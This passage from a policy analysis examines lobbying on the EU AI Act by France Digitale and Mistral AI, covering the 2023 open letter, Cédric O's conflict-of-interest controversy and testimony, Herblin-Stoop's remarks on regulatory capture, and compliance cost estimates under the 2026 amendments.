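In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission proposed extending the simplified quality management system to all small and medium-sized companies. France Digitale supported this in its March 2026 position, along with relief for small mid-caps (companies just too large to count as medium-sized). It also asked for startups and other innovative companies to get free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, and for sandboxes at European level so that conditions would not vary by country.

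France Digitale welcomed more time to prepare for the high-risk duties but wanted fixed start dates. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and other support, with a latest possible date. France Digitale opposed this mechanism and asked for 2 December 2027 for systems whose purpose the Act lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also wanted the Commission's guidelines at least six months before those dates, so that companies would have time to use them.

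The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is now in force. It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed purposes and by a year for regulated products. This doesn't prove France Digitale's influence, because the Commission's proposal already included both new start dates as the latest possible ones. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the law also simplifies some obligations for smaller organisations. Member states now have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, and a startup using one opened at that deadline would have only four months before the first high-risk duties apply.

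Late standards were one reason for the delay. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. That month they published the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. It should help with the largest expense in the estimates, but the other standards are still in preparation, so a startup that begins compliance work now may have to redo some of it later.

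Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only gained time. This is a fair criticism of the delay, which only postpones the cost of a new quality management system. A simplified system could reduce that cost, but nobody has published an estimate of the saving. Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026), in *Proposition de résolution européenne*, a French Senate text, welcome the fixed dates and the relief for small companies, but regret that the Commission proposed the package without an impact assessment.

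Estimates for the AI Act alone may miss part of the burden. In a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) found that the Act and other EU digital laws are individually well targeted but create significant complexity together. For example, a startup selling a CV ranker has to follow both the AI Act and the GDPR when handling the same personal data. Some of the compliance work will count toward both laws, but the company first has to identify which parts.

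## What Mistral and Herblin-Stoop argued, and what was already there

Mistral had made its main arguments about the AI Act before Herblin-Stoop joined. Cédric O, who had stepped down as digital minister in May 2022, represented the company in 2023. In April of that year he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, while advising it on public affairs.

### The open letter of June 2023

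In June 2023, soon after the Parliament voted for duties on foundation models, executives of about 150 European companies published an open letter titled *Artificial Intelligence*. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which investigates and campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that Cédric O launched the letter with Airbus chair René Obermann and the venture investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg.

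Mensch and his co-founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, signed. Noël signed as chief executive of France Digitale. O's entry describes him only as a former minister, so readers of the list could not tell that one of the organisers owned part of a company with a direct interest in the outcome. Neither Herblin-Stoop nor anyone else from Betclic, where she then worked, signed.

The signatories wrote that the Parliament's version would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases" and burden companies with disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. They warned that innovative companies might leave and investors withdraw, but gave no figures. They wanted the law to state only broad principles, with an expert EU body working out the details and adapting them as the technology changed.

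Noël's signature on the letter is the clearest sign of France Digitale's position on models that summer, since its own statement of 20 June had not mentioned them. The letter had asked for rules that an EU body could keep changing, which fits poorly with Hidalgo's later complaint that the Commission could change the criteria for the most capable models.

The letter's signatories were also less opposed to regulating models than Mistral was in its later statements. They accepted safety testing before release and a duty of care in developing models, both of which apply to a developer regardless of what its customers do with the model.

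### Mistral during the trilogues

Mensch took a harder line in the autumn. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) covers an October talk in which he described Mistral's models as a tool, "almost as a programming language", and argued that the people who build applications should make them safe. In a November statement quoted by Willison (2023), he wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He argued that governments ban malware written in the programming language C but do not regulate the language itself.

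The comparison with C is weak. Someone who cannot program cannot write malware in C, but a language model may write it for them on request, because it was trained on text that the developer chose. The comparison with engines does not help much either, because EU law limits the emissions of lorry engines and requires manufacturers to get approval before selling them. Mensch had a stronger argument about responsibility for particular products. Only the customer knows that it will use a general model to rank job applicants, and the developer cannot check every product built on its model.

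Others shared his view. DIGITALEUROPE took the same position that month, and on 20 November France, Germany and Italy put forward their plan for codes of conduct, as ITPro reported.

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German model developer, had a decisive influence on these negotiations. It documents a good deal of access to policymakers. Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after the company was founded, and the company attended a dinner with President Macron. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the startup Dust, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next.

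This is good evidence that the French government listened to startups, but weaker evidence that startups changed its position, since a government that wanted a national AI developer already had reason to oppose the rules. The three governments did not get everything they wanted, because the final Act contains binding duties for models. Corporate Europe Observatory still counts the result as a victory for the companies, since negotiators removed most of the obligations the Parliament had proposed. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final version was "perfectly manageable" for Mistral.

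### Cédric O's conflict of interest and his testimony

O's former office made his new role controversial. The High Authority for Transparency in Public Life, which oversees the ethics of French public officials, had barred him for three years from lobbying and from owning shares in the technology sector, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the lobbying ban more narrowly, as a ban on lobbying his former colleagues in government. French senators criticised his stake in Mistral and his influence on the country's position. Both he and Mensch sat on a government committee on generative AI.

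Jean-Noël Barrot, then digital minister, replied that the High Authority was responsible for preventing such conflicts and that the government had "listened to all stakeholders", as quoted by PYMNTS. His reply did not address whether O had respected the High Authority's conditions, which was what the critics were asking. Their criticism, however, was an allegation, not a ruling by the High Authority.

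O gave his own answer under oath in May 2026, to the Assemblée nationale inquiry that had heard Mensch the day before. Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy leading the inquiry's work, suggested that his position had shifted as he moved from the state to a company. He replied that it had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota), and that the provisions he objected to had entered the text in September 2023, long after he left office.

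The date is wrong, because he had already attacked the duties Parliament proposed for foundation models in a letter he signed in June 2023. He may have been thinking of the threshold based on computing power, which negotiators added later. He also said that the Commission started paying attention to large models after Elon Musk's letter about AI risks. Musk's letter dates from March 2023, three months after the Council had added general-purpose AI to its version of the Act.

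His claim of consistency is harder to judge. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes him as saying in 2022, while still a minister, that "we need more regulation", even if Europe and the United States ended up with different frameworks. A year later he organised a letter against the draft. His public emphasis certainly changed, but the two positions are compatible if he wanted strict rules for uses and none for models, which is roughly what he told the inquiry.

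O testified that the original text had been very balanced and that the mistake was to regulate the technology itself. He said no law regulates hammers, but hitting someone with one is illegal, a comparison he borrowed from Luc Julia, Renault's chief scientist and another signatory of the 2023 letter. Chatelain objected that a hammer does not decide where to strike, whereas a platform's algorithms choose what people see. O said he would accept very strong obligations for companies that work in a risky field or have so many users that society depends on them.

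He also told the inquiry that a developer must seek authorisation once training a model takes more than a certain amount of computing power. The Act requires only notification. Nobody has to approve the model before its release, although the Commission can later demand changes or restrict its sale.

O argued that this rule matters little to Mistral but is a problem for small new AI companies. A rough calculation suggests that few of them are near the threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs €2 an hour to rent:

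10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 7 million chip-hours ≈ €14 million

That pays for one successful training run, but not for salaries, data or failed experiments. O's worry is more convincing as a forecast, because he expects powerful models to become easier to train.

He disagreed with much of the industry on high-risk systems. He regretted the plan to delay the obligations for these systems, especially where children are concerned. His new company, which has about thirty employees, sells educational AI products to parents, and he admitted that the rules would not help his business. This makes his support for them more credible than most lobbying on the subject.

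### Herblin-Stoop at Paris city hall

Herblin-Stoop joined Mistral in the month O's advisory role ended. Her fullest public remarks on regulation are in Ville de Paris' *L'IA et le développement économique* (2024), the minutes of the city hearing of 3 April 2024. She said that Mistral wanted to preserve innovation without taking an anti-regulation stance, which would be "stérile" (pointless). She also said that regulators were trying not to repeat the mistakes made with social media.

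Her main complaint was that the more complex the rules are, the harder it is for startups to comply, while large companies can do so easily. Large companies might therefore let complicated rules pass to exclude their rivals. She called this regulatory capture, a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control.

She also defended releasing models openly, so that anyone can download and adapt them. Startups could build on them for free, she said, and regulators, researchers and associations could examine how they worked. Openness makes some checks easier, because an outsider can run thousands of tests without asking permission. But people who download Mistral's open models get the parameters, not the training data, so they cannot trace a bias to its source. Mistral also sold proprietary models, and the argument does not apply to those. Corporate Europe Observatory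 notes that Mensch did not want the Act to force him to disclose business secrets.

Openness is a further problem for the view that lawmakers should regulate uses. Herblin-Stoop told the councillors that Mistral had difficulty finding out what people did with its open models. A developer in that position cannot warn a customer about a dangerous use, cut off access, or recall copies already downloaded. This strengthens the case for testing a model before release.

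Herblin-Stoop described Mistral as a maker of engines rather than cars. Mensch had used the same image to argue against regulating models, but she used it to explain what the company sold and why it was vulnerable. She said that three competitors controlled the whole chain, from computing power to software, and that Mistral partly depended on them to reach customers. She wanted users to be able to choose the model behind a product, as they had gained a choice of web browser twenty years earlier. This is a demand for competition rules, which would mean more regulation of large firms.

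Her hosts also asked about Mistral's dependence on American companies. In February 2024 Mistral had announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that the companies' talks had overlapped with Mistral's lobbying on the Act. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. Herblin-Stoop told her hosts that the distribution deal was not exclusive and that no European company could invest the sums Mistral needed. The overlap weakened Mistral's claim that lighter rules would make Europe independent, though it does not prove that Microsoft directed the lobbying.

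### Do complex rules protect large companies?

A fixed cost protects established companies when it is large compared with what a newcomer can earn. The 50-person startup with the CV ranker would pay about €92,000 a year for compliance after the first year. If it keeps half its revenue after direct costs, it needs €184,000 in sales to cover this. That is more than a third of revenue for a company selling €500,000 a year, and less than half a percent for one selling €50 million.

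The effect shrinks if the law spares small companies or demands more of large ones. The AI Act does a little of both, with relief for small firms and extra duties for the most capable models. Large companies also did not act as if the model rules would protect them. In 2023, the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet policymakers while their companies lobbied against those rules. The companies may have preferred no rules to complex ones, so their lobbying does not refute Herblin-Stoop, but it makes deliberate exclusion less likely.

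Her argument is weaker for model developers than for startups that build applications. According to a December commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), expected compliance costs were about 1% of development costs for models less capable than GPT-4, which Mistral could afford. If that is roughly right, a lack of chips and capital keeps out far more competitors than the Act does. Herblin-Stoop herself told the councillors that late deliveries of computing power were holding back recruitment and innovation.

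Mistral has also outgrown the example. In May 2026 Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that five people at Mistral worked on compliance, covering data protection and copyright as well as the AI Act. He called this manageable for Mistral but frightening for someone starting a company. Five people would have been 12% of Mistral's staff when Herblin-Stoop spoke in Paris, but they were 0.5% of its 1,000 employees in May 2026. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, according to *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine* (Baba Aissa, 2026).

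Mistral is still small compared with Google, so the comparison with American competitors partly holds. Compared with the next European startup, however, Mistral is now the established company that can absorb the cost. The argument is still reasonable, but Mistral can no longer use itself as the main example.

### Mistral's positions in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Mensch described the Act as premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state" (Bertuzzi, 2025). He thought Europe's fragmented market was a bigger problem. He repeated this to the French deputies' inquiry in 2026, describing opening separate legal entities and learning different employment and tax rules in about ten countries. Noël made a similar argument to the inquiry.

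Mistral nevertheless supported a delay. Mensch signed a July 2025 letter from around fifty companies, according to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*. The signatories asked for a two-year pause before key obligations took effect, for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems (RCR Wireless, *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*). Academics and civil society groups opposed any delay that month in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The Commission kept to its timetable.

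A week after the companies' letter, the Commission received the final code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act written by thirteen independent experts, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). By 29 July Mistral had announced that it would sign and Meta had refused, as MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported. Mistral had asked for a pause and promised to comply in the same month. The two positions were consistent because, once the Commission had refused the pause, the code offered a clearer way to meet duties that were about to apply anyway.

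Herblin-Stoop also testified in May 2026, but left the AI Act to Mensch and discussed European proposals on cloud computing and public purchasing. She said a cloud provider should not count as sovereign merely because it has a legal entity in Europe. Authorities should check that no foreign company controls it and that its data is not subject to American law. She also supported a preference for European suppliers in public contracts, though she called it an imperfect tool.

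At the same hearing, Mensch said that regulating as a defence does not work because the costs favour large American companies. The two positions are compatible only if "regulation" means requirements for products, not rules about whom the state may buy from. Mistral has a commercial interest in that distinction because public customers provided about 20% of its software revenue.

### The arguments compared

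| Argument | Already in the debate | What Mistral kept | What Mistral added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses before models | The Commission's 2021 proposal; France Digitale and its allies in March 2023 | Duties should follow the use | The comparisons with engines and programming languages |
| Rules cost small firms more | France Digitale's warning of December 2021 | Complexity hurts startups most | Herblin-Stoop's warning that large firms could use complexity to exclude rivals |
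| Protect open source | A Brookings report of September 2022 | Rules should not restrict open release | Its own models as an example of technology open to inspection |
| European independence | France Digitale's call for public purchasing in February 2021 | Public demand should support European companies | A strict definition of a sovereign cloud |

Others made these arguments before Mistral existed. Not all of them originated with France Digitale, as ITPro traces the warning about open source to Brookings, an American think tank.

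Shared interests explain most of the resemblance. Any association of startups will object to fixed costs, and so will a startup with 43 employees. But the interests of model developers and the startups that build on their models diverge over how models should be regulated. Noël sided with the developers when she signed the 2023 letter, so her signature is more informative than a general complaint about costs.

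The letter is also the only documented campaign that brought together France Digitale's chief executive and Mistral's founders. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve and Charles Gorintin signed it for Alan, the health insurer they founded. According to Fortune, they were also founding advisers to Mistral and major shareholders in it, as was O.

None of them involves Herblin-Stoop. The president of MEDEF also signed, but Herblin-Stoop had left MEDEF eleven years earlier, so his signature is not evidence of her views. Her only known connection to France Digitale's campaign is that she later joined a company whose founders had signed the same letter as Noël.
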